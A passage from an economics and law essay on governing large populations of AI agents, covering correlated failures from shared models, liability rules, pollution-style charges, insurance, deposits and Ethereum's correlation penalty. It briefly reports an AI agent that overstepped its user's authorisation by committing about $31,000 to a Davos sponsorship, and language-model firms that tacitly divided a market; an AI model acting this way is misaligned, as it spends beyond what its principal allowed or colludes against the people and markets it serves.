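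A local check can help even when every agent receives the same price. Nardelli and Kühnlenz simulated washing machines that started when electricity was cheap, which caused sharp drops in voltage. The drops became much smaller when each machine also measured the voltage at its own connection before starting. Their model is a very simple circuit, but the idea would carry over easily to AI agents, which could check the current queue before acting on an announced price.

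### Varied models

Using several models reduces correlation to the extent that the models differ. Suppose choices have a correlation of 0.9 between copies of one model and 0.4 between different models. With a single model, the expected delay on the servers is about 0.975 hours. With four models in equal numbers, the average correlation falls to about 0.53 and the expected delay to 0.88 hours. Even with an unlimited number of models, the delay would still be 0.85 hours. Ross and colleagues make the same point in general terms in their appendix, where they write that mixing model families removes the effects specific to each family but not the effect of reading the same information.

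An authority or firm could choose models by how differently they behave rather than by who sells them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) estimated such differences for 38 models by compressing their written answers. Two texts with common patterns take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately, so the space saved measures how much the models' answers have in common beyond the frequency of letters and symbols. Tieman and Markou then tested the same models on ten separate benchmarks.

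Their measure of shared error is the agreement on wrong answers beyond what chance and tempting questions would produce, with a maximum of 1. It averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different ones. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers were, on their own, almost unrelated to shared error. The result is a correlation across existing models, so it doesn't prove that replacing a model with a more unusual one would halve the shared errors. Even the most different pairs still shared some errors.

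Using a variety of models can also reduce accuracy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the case for using many algorithms holds if the single alternative is only about as good as each of them. Suppose one excellent model runs all 1,000 agents and has a 1% chance of misreading a tariff, in which case every agent misreads it. Ten weaker models, running 100 agents each, each have an independent 5% chance of misreading it. On average, 10 agents misread the tariff with the single model and 50 with the ten. The chance that at least 300 agents misread it is about the same, 1% with one model and 1.2% with ten. Variety still makes it almost impossible for all 1,000 to be wrong at once, which matters most if harm grows faster than the number of errors.

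Firms have little reason to provide this variety themselves. Ross and colleagues point out that each firm gains by using the most capable model available, even when everyone would be better off with a more mixed population. Similarity is then itself an externality. An authority could charge more for using the most common models, or impose penalties that rise when many agents fail together.

### Different instructions for different agents

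Under a correct charge, the two servers cost the same when agents are split evenly between them. An agent therefore can't tell from the prices which half of the population it belongs to, and identical agents will all choose the same server.

In 1974, the economist Robert Aumann described a way to fill such gaps. In a correlated equilibrium, a device draws a set of instructions at random and gives each agent only its own. The agents know how the device works, and none gains by disobeying if the others obey. A traffic light is an example, showing green to one road and red to the other. Nardelli and Kühnlenz note that drivers stop at red partly because they know that all other drivers understand the signal the same way.

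Suppose there are ten agents and a shared server on which each job takes 6 minutes times the number of jobs there, so five jobs take 30 minutes each. The device picks five agents at random to use the server, and the charge for using it is worth 27 minutes.

| Instruction | Cost of obeying | Cost of disobeying |
|---|---|---|
| Use the shared server | 30 + 27 = 57 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Use a private server | 60 minutes | 36 + 27 = 63 minutes |

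Every agent loses 3 minutes by disobeying, so the even split holds from the first round, without any swings. Without the charge, the device could not do this, because an agent sent to a private server could cut its delay from 60 minutes to 36 by ignoring the instruction. The charge also makes the two instructions almost equally attractive, so a firm has little reason to register extra copies of its agent in the hope of better draws.

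Independent coin tosses would do nearly as well as the device in a large population. With ten agents, they give an expected delay of 0.775 hours instead of 0.75, and with 1,000 agents the difference is negligible. The device is more useful when there are few agents or when their coin tosses may not be independent.

A random draw ignores how much each job is worth. If some jobs are urgent, an auction of slots is better, because it also gives agents different answers but bases them on their bids. But identical agents with identical jobs will make identical bids. In the market that Nazir and Hiskens simulated, every device that bid at or above the announced price could run, so devices with equal bids switched on and off together. An auction that names individual winners and breaks ties at random would split them up.

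## Can liability do the work of a tax?

Before an authority can tax a risky activity, it has to estimate how much harm the activity will do. Strict liability removes that step, because the responsible party pays afterwards for the harm that actually happened. Suppose an AI agent tidying shared folders has a 10% chance per job of destroying $100 worth of a stranger's data. The right tax is $10 a job, but an authority that believes the chance is 1% will charge $1. Under strict liability, the agent's principal pays $100 after about one job in ten, or $10 a job on average, whatever the authority believes.

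The principal still has to judge the risk before deciding whether to run the agent. It will soon learn about common accidents from its bills, since an accident that happens in about one job in ten will usually occur 80 to 120 times in 1,000 jobs. An accident that happens once in 100,000 jobs probably won't occur in those 1,000, and the principal may then act as if it cost nothing. Claims can also take years, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

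Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, uses Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge to defend general tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, against AI-specific legislation. The argument supports strict liability better than negligence, because a court applying negligence needs some of that scattered knowledge to decide how careful the agent should have been.

### Care and quantity

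*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) gives the standard comparison of the two rules. In the folder example, making a backup first costs $3 a job and halves the chance of an accident to 5%. The backup is worth making because it reduces expected harm by $5. Each job then costs society $8, made up of $3 for the backup and $5 in remaining expected harm.

| Rule | Principal's cost without a backup | Principal's cost with a backup | Does a job worth $6 go ahead? | Gain to society |
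|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $3 | Yes, without a backup | −$4 |
| Negligence | $10 | $3 | Yes, with a backup | −$2 |
| Strict liability | $10 | $8 | No | $0 |

Both rules induce care, but under negligence a careful principal owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. It therefore goes ahead with every job worth more than $3, including those worth less than the $8 each job costs society. Shavell's example is a motorist who drives carefully but too much, even on a whim, because pedestrians bear the remaining risk.

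If the injurer is a business, the same error appears in its prices. In Shavell's taxi example, careful drivers pay no damages under negligence, so fares are too low and people take too many rides. Strict liability raises fares by the expected harm to pedestrians. The number of jobs AI agents do may matter even more than the number of taxi rides, since a firm can add a thousand copies of an agent without hiring anyone. Under negligence, the firm pays for a thousand backups but not for the accidents that happen despite them.

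Strict liability also makes use of what each principal knows about its own costs. A backup might cost one principal $7 because its files are very large. The backup is then wasteful, since it prevents only $5 of harm. Under strict liability, the principal skips it and pays for the extra accidents. Under a negligence rule, if the court applies the same standard to everyone, this principal spends $7 to avoid $10 of expected damages. A court could set a separate standard for each principal only if it knew their costs.

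Negligence has an advantage over strict liability when many victims never claim. Under strict liability, a backup saves the principal $5 multiplied by the share of victims who claim, so it is worth its $3 cost only if that share is above 60%. Under negligence, a backup removes the principal's whole expected bill, which is $10 multiplied by the same share, so a share above 30% is enough. If half the victims claim, a backup is worth buying only under negligence.

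Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, criticises courts for generally reserving strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. If a court insisted that the activity be uncommon, strict liability would stop applying to AI agents as they spread, just when the number of jobs they did mattered most.

### Two parties, one payment

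Shavell's result, as described so far, assumes that only the injurer can prevent accidents. People who store data can also reduce the harm, by keeping their own copies or by storing less in shared folders. For both sides to make the right choices, these people and the principal would each need to bear the full $100 loss.

Liability can't make both parties bear the full loss, because it only moves the loss from one to the other. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm done gives both of them the right incentives for how much care to take and how much of their activity to do. Under negligence, both take care but the injurer does too much of the activity. Under strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, which denies compensation to a careless victim, both take care but the victim does too much. Shavell advises choosing the rule according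 to whose activity it is more important to reduce. With AI agents, that will often be the principal's, because agents are so easy to multiply.

A tax doesn't have this limit. If the principal pays the state $100 for each accident and the victim gets nothing, both bear the full loss and so have the correct incentives. But few legal systems would accept leaving victims of serious injuries uncompensated.

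### Harm that many agents cause together

The difficulty grows with the number of agents. Suppose five firms' agents each send 10 requests an hour to a public archive, and each request does $1 of harm by slowing the archive for its readers. An agent that gives up *a* requests loses results worth a²/2 dollars. The best cut is therefore one request each, because at that point the last bit of traffic given up is worth $1 to the firm, which equals the harm it does. The archive can count the total number of requests but cannot tell which agent sent them.

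A civil court normally asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If five firms are equally likely to have sent a particular request, the chance that any one of them sent it is only 20%, so all five could escape liability. Courts also commonly ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's action, which can clear everyone when agents act alike. If a server fails whenever more than 500 agents use it and 1,000 arrive together, removing any one of them would not prevent the failure. Courts can instead use other methods, such as asking whether each defendant was a substantial factor in the harm, but these work better with a few defendants than with a thousand.

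Under joint and several liability, a victim who can show that several parties were at fault can collect the full compensation from any one of them. In an example from Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), a victim loses $100,000 and is 1% at fault, while one defendant is 1% at fault and the other 98%. The victim may collect the full $99,000 from the defendant who is 1% at fault. That defendant would typically then have to recover most of it from the other. This protects the victim if one defendant cannot pay, but the victim cannot collect the same compensation twice.

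That limit weakens the incentive. If the five firms end up splitting the archive's loss equally, an extra request costs its sender 20 cents instead of $1. The economist Bengt Holmstrom showed in 1982 that any team whose members share a result has this problem if the shares must add up to exactly the total, because they cannot then give every member the full value of its own contribution. The solution is to let the payments add up to more or less than the total.

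Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, applied this to fertiliser, pesticides and soil that wash off many farms into one stream. In her scheme, which a journal published in 1988, the authority measures only the total pollution x and sets a target X. Each farm pays

t × (x − X)

and receives money if the result is negative. The authority may add a fixed penalty k, or use it instead, whenever x exceeds X. If the harm per unit is constant, t on its own should equal that harm. Every farm then faces the full cost of its own pollution, even though nobody measures it.

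The table applies this to the archive, with t = $1 and a target of zero. The gain to society is the harm avoided minus the results lost. It doesn't include the payments.

| Rule | Cost of one more request to those deciding | Cut by each agent | Total collected | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | $0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Firms split the harm equally | $0.20 | 0.2 | $49 | $0.90 |
| Each firm pays for all the harm | $1 | 1 | $225 | $2.50 |
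| The same, but the firms cooperate | $5 | 5 | $125 | −$37.50 |

When each firm pays for all the harm, traffic settles at the best level, but the authority collects five times the $45 of harm. With a thousand firms it would collect a thousand times the harm, and many firms would leave the market even if their agents did more good than damage. Karp (1998) examines this problem in *Nonpoint Source Pollution Taxes and Excessive Tax Burden*. Setting a target reduces the burden. If the archive sets the target, X, at 45 requests, a firm owes nothing once every agent has cut back as needed, but the next request still costs it $1. But the authority must know the best total to choose that target.

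Cooperation is a greater danger. One more request adds $1 to each of the five bills, so firms that decide together treat it as costing $5 and cut five times too much. This is profitable because, at 25 requests, each firm has given up results worth $12.50 but receives $20 for being below the target. The authority could prevent this by charging for traffic above the target and paying nothing for traffic below it. Cooperating firms would then have no reason to go below the target of 45.

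AI agents may end up in this position without an agreement. The language-model firms in the Cournot experiment divided their market without communicating. A single firm may also run several of the agents. If it runs all five and gets a bill for each, it will cut as much as the cooperating group did, so the authority should bill each firm once rather than once per agent.

Fixed penalties can also create a bad equilibrium alongside a good one. Suppose each firm pays $5 if total requests exceed 45. If the other four firms have each cut one request, the fifth can avoid the penalty by cutting one too, at a cost of 50 cents. If the others have cut nothing, it would have to cut five requests at a cost of $12.50, so it prefers to pay the penalty. A penalty above $12.50 would remove this no-cut equilibrium but allow others in which one firm makes the entire cut. Segerson and Wu (2006) likewise find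 that the design of a tax on total pollution determines whether the cheapest solution is the only equilibrium.

Several laboratory experiments, with people as the polluters, have found that charges on total pollution can achieve the desired reduction. Reaching it at the lowest cost is harder when polluters differ, because the regulator doesn't know how much each should cut. There seem to be no comparable experiments with AI agents yet.

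Segerson's scheme also loses part of liability's appeal, because the authority must estimate the harm, each polluter's costs and how each polluter affects the total. Measuring conduct is often better. If the archive could see how many requests each agent sent, a negligence rule could require every agent to cut one request. A firm that ignored the rule would save 50 cents and owe at least the $1 of extra harm, whatever the other firms did. This works without excess payments but requires records of what each agent did.

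### Developer, deployer or user?

Even when one agent clearly caused the harm, several people or firms may have contributed. A developer builds the model or the agent, a deployer offers it to others or puts it to work, and a user gives it instructions. One firm can have more than one of these roles.

The main argument for charging developers is that they can often prevent accidents at the lowest cost. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that users may be unable to spot a defect in an agent, or to fix it if they do. Many legal scholars therefore favour treating AI failures as product defects under strict liability. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability on the ground that building and deploying advanced AI is abnormally dangerous.

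A developer doesn't know what each user will do with its agent. Suppose careful users cause $1 of expected harm per task, careless users cause $9, and there are equal numbers of each. A developer that pays for all the harm but can't tell users apart has to add $5 to the price of every task. Careful users then buy too little and careless ones too much, as with the uniform charges that Diamond studied. Gabison and Xian note that developers may resist liability for risks they cannot anticipate, and that contracts could divide these risks between provider and user. Such contracts are Coase's solution, and they work only after legislators and courts have made clear who is liable to begin with.

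Deployers decide which tasks to delegate and how closely to supervise the agents. The law already makes employers pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, a rule called vicarious liability. Nguyen and colleagues set out an argument for treating agents the same way. If a firm owed less for harm caused by software than for harm caused by an employee, the law would give the firm a reason to replace its staff. In one Pennsylvania case they cite, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the 64% total passed the 60% threshold that made the employer jointly and severally liable.

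Users can be at fault for choosing an unsuitable agent or failing to supervise it. But their instructions may leave many decisions to the agent. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) discusses a man who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorised the agent to seek access, but not to spend that much.

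Yao proposes that courts use the interaction log to find where the agent left the task the user had authorised. If the agent drifts away from any plan its user could have endorsed, responsibility moves towards the developer, under product liability or rules like those for an employee who goes off on their own business. If the user controls each step, the agent is an ordinary tool. Between these extremes, responsibility depends on who controlled how the task was done and who relied on whose expertise.

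Such logs would help with the Davos case, but much less with the crowded server, where even a perfect log may show only that a thousand agents each made a normal request. Deployers may also keep poor logs if a complete record could be used against them, unless a missing record counts against them too. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that conventional monitoring, incentives and enforcement will work for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed. He argues for new technical and legal infrastructure that supports visibility as well as liability. Liability depends on visibility because a court cannot hold an agent's principal liable for conduct that nobody can reconstruct.

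Choosing one party to pay doesn't solve the sharing problem. Suppose a developer can halve the risk with better training and a user can halve it again with better supervision. Each should face the whole loss, because dividing it between them, whether by court or contract, weakens both incentives. One solution is to make the developer strictly liable but let it recover the money from a user who fell below a clear standard of care. This gives both a reason to be careful. The charge on the number of tasks still falls on the developer alone, but the developer passes it on to users through the price.

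### The law at the end of 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces its 1985 product liability law. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states must have matching national laws in force by 9 December. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products released on that day under neither law. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* sets out the correction.

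The directive treats software as a product, and Nguyen and colleagues note that this includes AI systems. A person who suffers harm has to prove that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This requirement makes the directive weaker than Shavell's strict liability. If an agent meets both standards and still causes an accident, the manufacturer owes nothing under the directive, so the agent's price doesn't reflect all the harm it causes.

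Several provisions deal with the difficulty of proof. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the manufacturer does not comply. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes them excessively hard to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer may try to rebut these presumptions. Together, these rules give developers a reason to keep usable logs.

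A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence could be important for AI developers, who often cannot predict how their models will behave. The same test applies while the manufacturer still controls the product, so a developer that keeps updating its agent has to keep up with new knowledge.

The Colorado General Assembly chose a narrower rule in a May 2026 act on automated decision-making. For claims of unlawful discrimination in consequential decisions, such as those about employment, courts must divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to how much each contributed. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had intended, documented, advertised, configured or otherwise provided for. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies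 to decisions made from that date.

| | EU directive | Colorado act |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Injury, damage to property and loss of data, outside purely professional use | Unlawful discrimination |
| Who can be liable | Manufacturers, including makers of components, and in some cases importers, distributors and online platforms | Developers and deployers |
| What triggers payment | A defect that causes damage | A breach of existing anti-discrimination law |
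| Several parties liable | Jointly and severally | By relative fault, with no new joint and several liability |
| Contracts that shift liability | Cannot limit what the victim receives | Often void between developer and deployer |

Both laws leave most of the harms in this field uncovered. The directive compensates only natural persons, so the archive could not claim for slow service, nor could a firm whose purchasing agent paid too much or a business that lost its working files. These victims would have to rely on contracts or ordinary national law. As a tax, the directive has a narrow base, and a developer focused on reducing its payments would worry more about deleting family photographs than business accounts.

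Colorado voids most contract terms that make a developer or deployer cover damages for the other's conduct, though it allows insurance. This prevents a powerful developer from pushing all its costs onto small deployers. It also prevents the bargaining Coase would have allowed, in which the two could move the cost to whichever of them could avoid the harm more cheaply.

According to Yao, California's AB 316 bars those who develop, modify or use an AI system from defending themselves simply by saying that it acted autonomously. Under Colorado's act, using automated technology is likewise no excuse for a violation. Lawmakers have begun to establish that somebody must pay, but juries often decide how much each party pays.

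### What jurors do with the AI's share

An AI system can't be a defendant, yet people often blame it. In a preregistered experiment from November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues gave each of 199 American participants two of four short cases. In one case, an AI system leaked a manuscript that an editor had given it. The participants divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI, then divided it again after learning that the AI could not legally bear any.

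Of the participants who passed the checks, 36% put some fault on the AI in at least one case. In the manuscript case, three of them first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The table shows what each of them did with the AI's 15% and how a $100,000 loss would then be divided if each party pays its own share.

| Participant | Deployer pays | User pays | Victim receives |
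|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | $55,000 | $35,000 | $90,000 |
| P099 | $47,000 | $41,000 | $88,000 |
| P033 | $30,000 | $45,000 | $75,000 |

Three people who had agreed about everything would charge the parties different amounts for the same conduct. P167 moved the AI's whole share to the deployer, and P099 scaled up the other shares in proportion. P033 raised the victim's and the user's shares but lowered the deployer's.

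Nguyen and colleagues call it leakage when blame for the AI moves to the victim or the user. Blame leaked in 73% of the cases in which participants had blamed the AI, assuming the deployer should take the AI's whole share, and in 27% assuming the three remaining parties should keep their original proportions. The 73% figure depends on a contestable view of what deployers owe, and the researchers designed two of the four scenarios so that the deployer had not contributed to the harm. The 27% figure may include ordinary inconsistency, because no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI included both times.

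In the last part of the experiment, some participants learned about rules under which a small change in fault can cause a large change in payment. Under one, a victim who is 49% at fault for a $100,000 loss receives $51,000, but a victim who is 50% at fault receives nothing. A live calculator showed participants the consequences. Those who had learned about these rules moved a party across the threshold in only 10 of 258 decisions, compared with 3 of 131 among those who had learned about smoother rules. In the pooled results, the threshold rules made an outcome on the victim's side of the threshold 3.9 percentage points more likely, with a margin of error from almost zero to 7.6 points.

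The participants who crossed the 50% threshold did not mention the money. One lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and otherwise repeated the earlier explanation. Others made new arguments about the facts, and one assumed an assurance about data safety that was not in the case.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that American legislators could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without much risk that jurors would invent fault to make a rich defendant pay. Such a rule would help a victim when blame shifts to a user with little money, but not when it shifts to the victim alone, as happened in 23 of the 97 decisions that blamed the AI. The participants decided online, without lawyers or other jurors, so real verdicts may vary less.

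### Do different laws still send a common signal?

Unlike a tax, liability has no amount set in advance. An agent that weighs fines poorly when its instructions state them would have even more trouble predicting a verdict. Liability therefore has to influence the agent mainly through its developer and principal, who see the claims, settlements and insurance premiums.

The signal should be fairly uniform within the European Union, because member states may not adopt stricter or looser rules than the directive except where it allows them to. A state may abolish the defence based on scientific knowledge for certain kinds of product, and national law determines which non-material losses, such as distress, a victim can recover. Claims based on negligence or contract are also still governed by national law.

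The differences are greater in the United States, where states have different rules on whether a partly careless victim gets anything and when one defendant must pay another's share. Suppose a developer is 30% at fault for a $100,000 loss and the deployer, who is at fault for the rest, is bankrupt. The developer owes $30,000 in a state where each party pays only its own share, and $100,000 in a state with joint and several liability.

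Such differences needn't prevent liability from working, since a developer usually sells one model in many places. If it has to build the backup into every copy or none, it compares the $3 cost on every job with the $5 in damages saved on each job where strict liability applies. The backup saves money once more than 60% of jobs are in such places, and people elsewhere then benefit too. Below 60%, the developer leaves it out everywhere and pays the damages. A large market with strict rules can therefore raise the level of care worldwide, while a small one may hardly affect it. If the developer can switch the backup on by region, it has a financial reason to do so only where strict liability applies.

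A firm can avoid a tax on data centres by moving abroad more easily than it can avoid liability. When a manufacturer is outside the European Union, the directive also makes the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative liable. If there is neither, the firm that stores and ships the product is liable, though there may be no such firm when software is sold as a download.

Liability laws that vary by state could reduce the risk that all agents react at once, because a ruling in one state would change the incentives of only some of them. That benefit would disappear if a developer ran all its agents on one model and adjusted it after every large verdict, since its agents everywhere would change their behaviour with the next update.

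## Do penalties still deter when many agents fail at once?

A fine or a damages award can deter a principal only up to the amount that it can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the standard analysis. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability, because either would take everything they own. An injurer with assets y who may do harm h therefore chooses the level of care x that minimises

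x + p(x) × min(y, h)

where p(x) is the chance of an accident. The best level for society minimises x + p(x) × h. If y is smaller than h, the injurer takes too little care and also does too much of the activity.

The agent that tidies shared folders had a 10% chance of destroying $100 worth of data, and a backup costing $3 halved that chance. Suppose the $3 is the cost of a delay, so it doesn't reduce what the principal could pay in damages. Under strict liability, a backup saves the principal an average of 5% of its assets, so the principal makes one only if it has more than $60. Under negligence, a backup removes all of the expected damages, which are 10% of the principal's assets, so it makes one if it has more than $30. Shavell proves in general that negligence can induce care from injurers who are too poor for strict liability to do so. Under strict liability, a principal with $40 would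 skip the backup and accept any job worth more than $4, although each job does $10 of expected harm.

### How a shared error makes a solvent firm insolvent

A firm can be rich enough to pay for ordinary accidents and still be judgment-proof if its agents fail together. Suppose a firm with $10,000 runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 5% chance of doing $100 of harm in a year. If the failures are independent, about 50 agents fail and the firm owes about $5,000, which it can pay. If instead either all the agents make the same mistake at once or none do, the firm has a 5% chance of owing $100,000, and it can pay only a tenth of that. Its expected payment falls from $5,000 to $500 a year, while the expected harm stays the same.

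*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2026) describes this danger in AI legal advice. Early-stage companies with little money can serve thousands of users cheaply. One systematic error could do far more damage than such a company could pay for, which gives it less reason to look for the error.

### Ten fines for a thousand failures

Joint failure also weakens a penalty if the authority has too few investigators. Suppose the 1,000 agents now belong to different principals, the fine for a failure is 100, and the authority can punish at most ten failures, which it picks at random. If the failures are independent, about 50 agents fail and the authority collects ten fines totaling 1,000, so the expected fine is 1 per agent. If all the agents share one model and fail together, the authority collects the same 1,000, but only 5% of the time, so the expected fine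 is 0.05 per agent. If the authority could punish every failure, the expected fine would be 5 per agent in both cases.

An individual agent has a stronger reason to use the common model than the gap between 1 and 0.05 suggests. If all the others already use it, then when an agent with its own model fails, it usually fails alone, and the authority has plenty of capacity to punish it. Its expected fine is about 4.75, or 95 times what it would be on the common model. An agent that cared only about fines would prefer the common model even if that model failed up to 84% of the time.

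The authority could make up for the failures it doesn't punish by raising the fine. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* distinguishes injurers who escape detection from those who cannot pay, two groups that economists had often treated as one. A larger fine deters the first group but not the second. To recover the full harm from ten offenders after N failures, the authority would have to charge each 10N. That is 500 after 50 failures and 10,000 after 1,000, which many principals could not pay.

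A common cause can also make enforcement easier. If one investigation shows what went wrong in the model, the authority may be able to bill all 1,000 principals without examining each case. The limit of ten is more realistic if each case depends on its particular instructions or victim.

### Too many to fail

An authority may be able to punish everyone and still decide not to. It can suspend ten faulty agents without much disruption, but suspending a thousand could stop deliveries and payments for people who did nothing wrong.

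Banks have a similar escape. In *Too many to fail*, Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007) model two banks that each choose one of two industries to lend to. If one bank fails, the other buys it and runs it well. If both fail, the only buyers left are outsiders, who would run them worse, so a rescue can be the regulator's cheapest option. The owners of a failed bank therefore do better if the other bank has failed too.

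A simplified version shows when this makes banks choose the same industry. Suppose each bank fails with probability q. A rescue is worth B to a bank's owners, and buying a failed rival cheaply is worth G. If the banks lend to different industries and fail independently, these two possibilities are worth q(1 − q)G + q²B to each bank. In the same industry they always fail together, so the rescue is worth qB and neither ever buys the other. The gain from choosing the same industry is

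q(1 − q)(B − G)

which is positive whenever a rescue is worth more than a cheap purchase.

Small banks have more reason to copy large banks than large banks have to copy them. A small bank can rarely afford to buy a large one, and it is more likely to be rescued if the large bank fails too. A large bank's chance of rescue doesn't improve in this way when a small bank fails, and it can buy the small bank if only the small bank fails, so it prefers to differ from the small bank. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite a study of lending before the debt crisis of 1982–84, in which regional American banks followed the decisions of 24 large ones. That fits their theory, but the regional banks may instead have trusted the judgement of their bigger rivals.

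The regulator would like to promise never to rescue any bank, but the banks would not believe it, because rescue is cheaper once both have failed. It could instead take most of the owners' shares during a rescue, which lowers B. The amount it can take is limited, because in the model owners left with too small a share choose bad projects that benefit them privately.

The same logic could apply to small firms choosing an AI model. A firm expects a penalty if its agent fails alone, but it may hope for an amnesty if the agents of the largest firms fail on the same day. Firms also choose popular models because they are good, so no one could tell from their choices alone whether they were counting on an amnesty.

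### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can make a principal pay for harm that exceeds its assets, because the principal pays a yearly premium instead of one enormous bill. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, their expected liability is $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, which is closer to the expected harm of $10,000.

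Such people often won't buy insurance voluntarily. In the earlier example, someone with $30,000 who bought cover for the full $100,000 would spend 70% of the premium on losses they would never have had to pay.

How insurance affects care depends on what the insurer can observe. If the insurer lowers the premium when a customer reduces the risk, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth $500 to the person with $500,000 of cover, compared with $100 without insurance. If the insurer cannot see how careful its customers are, cover makes them less careful, and they may take less care than if they had only their own assets to lose.

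The insurer has to charge more when agents can fail together. With 1,000 independent agents, claims come to about $5,000 a year, and an extra $1,600 in reserve would cover claims in about 99 years out of 100. If all the agents share a model, the insurer needs a reserve of $95,000 instead. If investors want a return of 10% a year on the reserve, the annual premium is about $5.16 per agent when the agents are independent and $14.50 when they share a model. An insurer that priced policies this way would make the shared model almost three times as expensive to cover, which would counteract the incentive to fail together.

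For this to work, the insurer has to know which agents share a model and hold the full reserve. If it keeps only $10,000, it can offer everyone a low premium, but a joint failure will bankrupt it and make it the judgment-proof party. Pooling the customers of a single service doesn't help either. Amir and colleagues want to spread losses across all users of AI legal services, but if an error harms every user of one service, those users have nobody to share the loss with. The insurer would have to cover many services that fail for different reasons.

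*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, December 2025) examines whether insurers could reduce harm from the most advanced AI models. Insurers can inspect their customers, set conditions for cover, charge safer firms less and pay for safety research. Trout counts insurance as a net benefit only if these efforts outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages. The record in other industries is mixed, since critics can point to insurers that underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

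Trout expects insurance to reduce harm most for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the product's buyers, because market pressure does little to prevent those. But insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. If an insurance requirement allowed such exclusions, agents could meet it with policies that covered one agent failing alone but not many failing together, and the common model would keep its advantage.

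The paper therefore recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks and only from a few major developers. These developers would share one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. The requirement would also bar pure captives, which a company sets up to insure only itself. A mutual would give each developer a reason to watch the others, because all of them would share the cost of an accident. But a few developers make a small pool, and an error common to their models could produce claims from all of them at once. The case for the mutual rests on theory and on experience in other industries. Trout works for an insurance company that specialises in AI, although the company did not fund the research.

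### Deposits

The authority could instead require a deposit before an agent starts work and keep it if the agent does harm. A deposit of $100 for each of the 1,000 agents would cover the full $100,000 even if all of them failed together. Nobody would need to collect money from the principals afterward, though someone would still have to prove that the harm occurred.

At a return of 10% a year, tying up $100 in a deposit costs $10 a year per agent. This is close to the cost of the insurer's reserve when all the agents share a model, but about 60 times its cost when they fail independently. A deposit also costs the same for every model, so it removes the reward for using the same model as many other agents but doesn't penalize doing so.

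A high deposit shuts out some agents that would do more good than harm. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but has expected losses of only about $100,000. An owner willing to pay the $100,000 might not have the $2 million needed to meet a strict asset requirement. The 2005 paper shows that the best requirement is below the full harm. Owners with assets just short of the full harm already have almost the right incentives, so letting them operate does society little harm, and some of them would do more good than harm.

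The deposit covers harm only up to its own size, and only for those who have a claim on it. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes that AI agents pay each other through contracts on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The agent that orders a task puts the payment into the contract, which releases it when the other agent proves that the task is done. This protects the two parties but not a third party whose files the agent deletes while doing the task.

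Agents usually have nothing to deposit, so Xu suggests that they pledge their reputation, which would suffer if they defaulted. Damaging an agent's reputation doesn't compensate the victim, and the agent might escape the damage by creating a new identity. Joint failure also weakens this penalty. Acharya and Yorulmazer discuss earlier work by Raghuram Rajan, in which the market is more forgiving of a bank's losses when the whole sector is doing badly. Customers may likewise excuse an agent for a mistake that every other agent made.

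### Ethereum's correlation penalty

Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is ether (ETH), requires deposits and imposes a penalty that rises when many participants fail together. Its validators, the computers that confirm transactions, each have a deposit, or stake, of at least 32 ETH. The network confiscates part of the stake if a validator contradicts itself, for example by voting for two versions of the same record. eth2book's *Slashing*, a technical guide, attributes nearly all such cases so far to operators who mistakenly ran the same validator on two machines. But many contradictions at once could be an attack on the ledger.

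The network calculates the main penalty 18 days after the offence, as

min(B, 3 × B × S/T)

where B is the validator's stake, S is the total stake of all validators caught within 18 days before or after it, and T is all the stake in the network. The code in Ethereum's *Beacon chain* specification has used a more precise version of this calculation since an upgrade called Electra. Before that, rounding reduced small penalties to zero.

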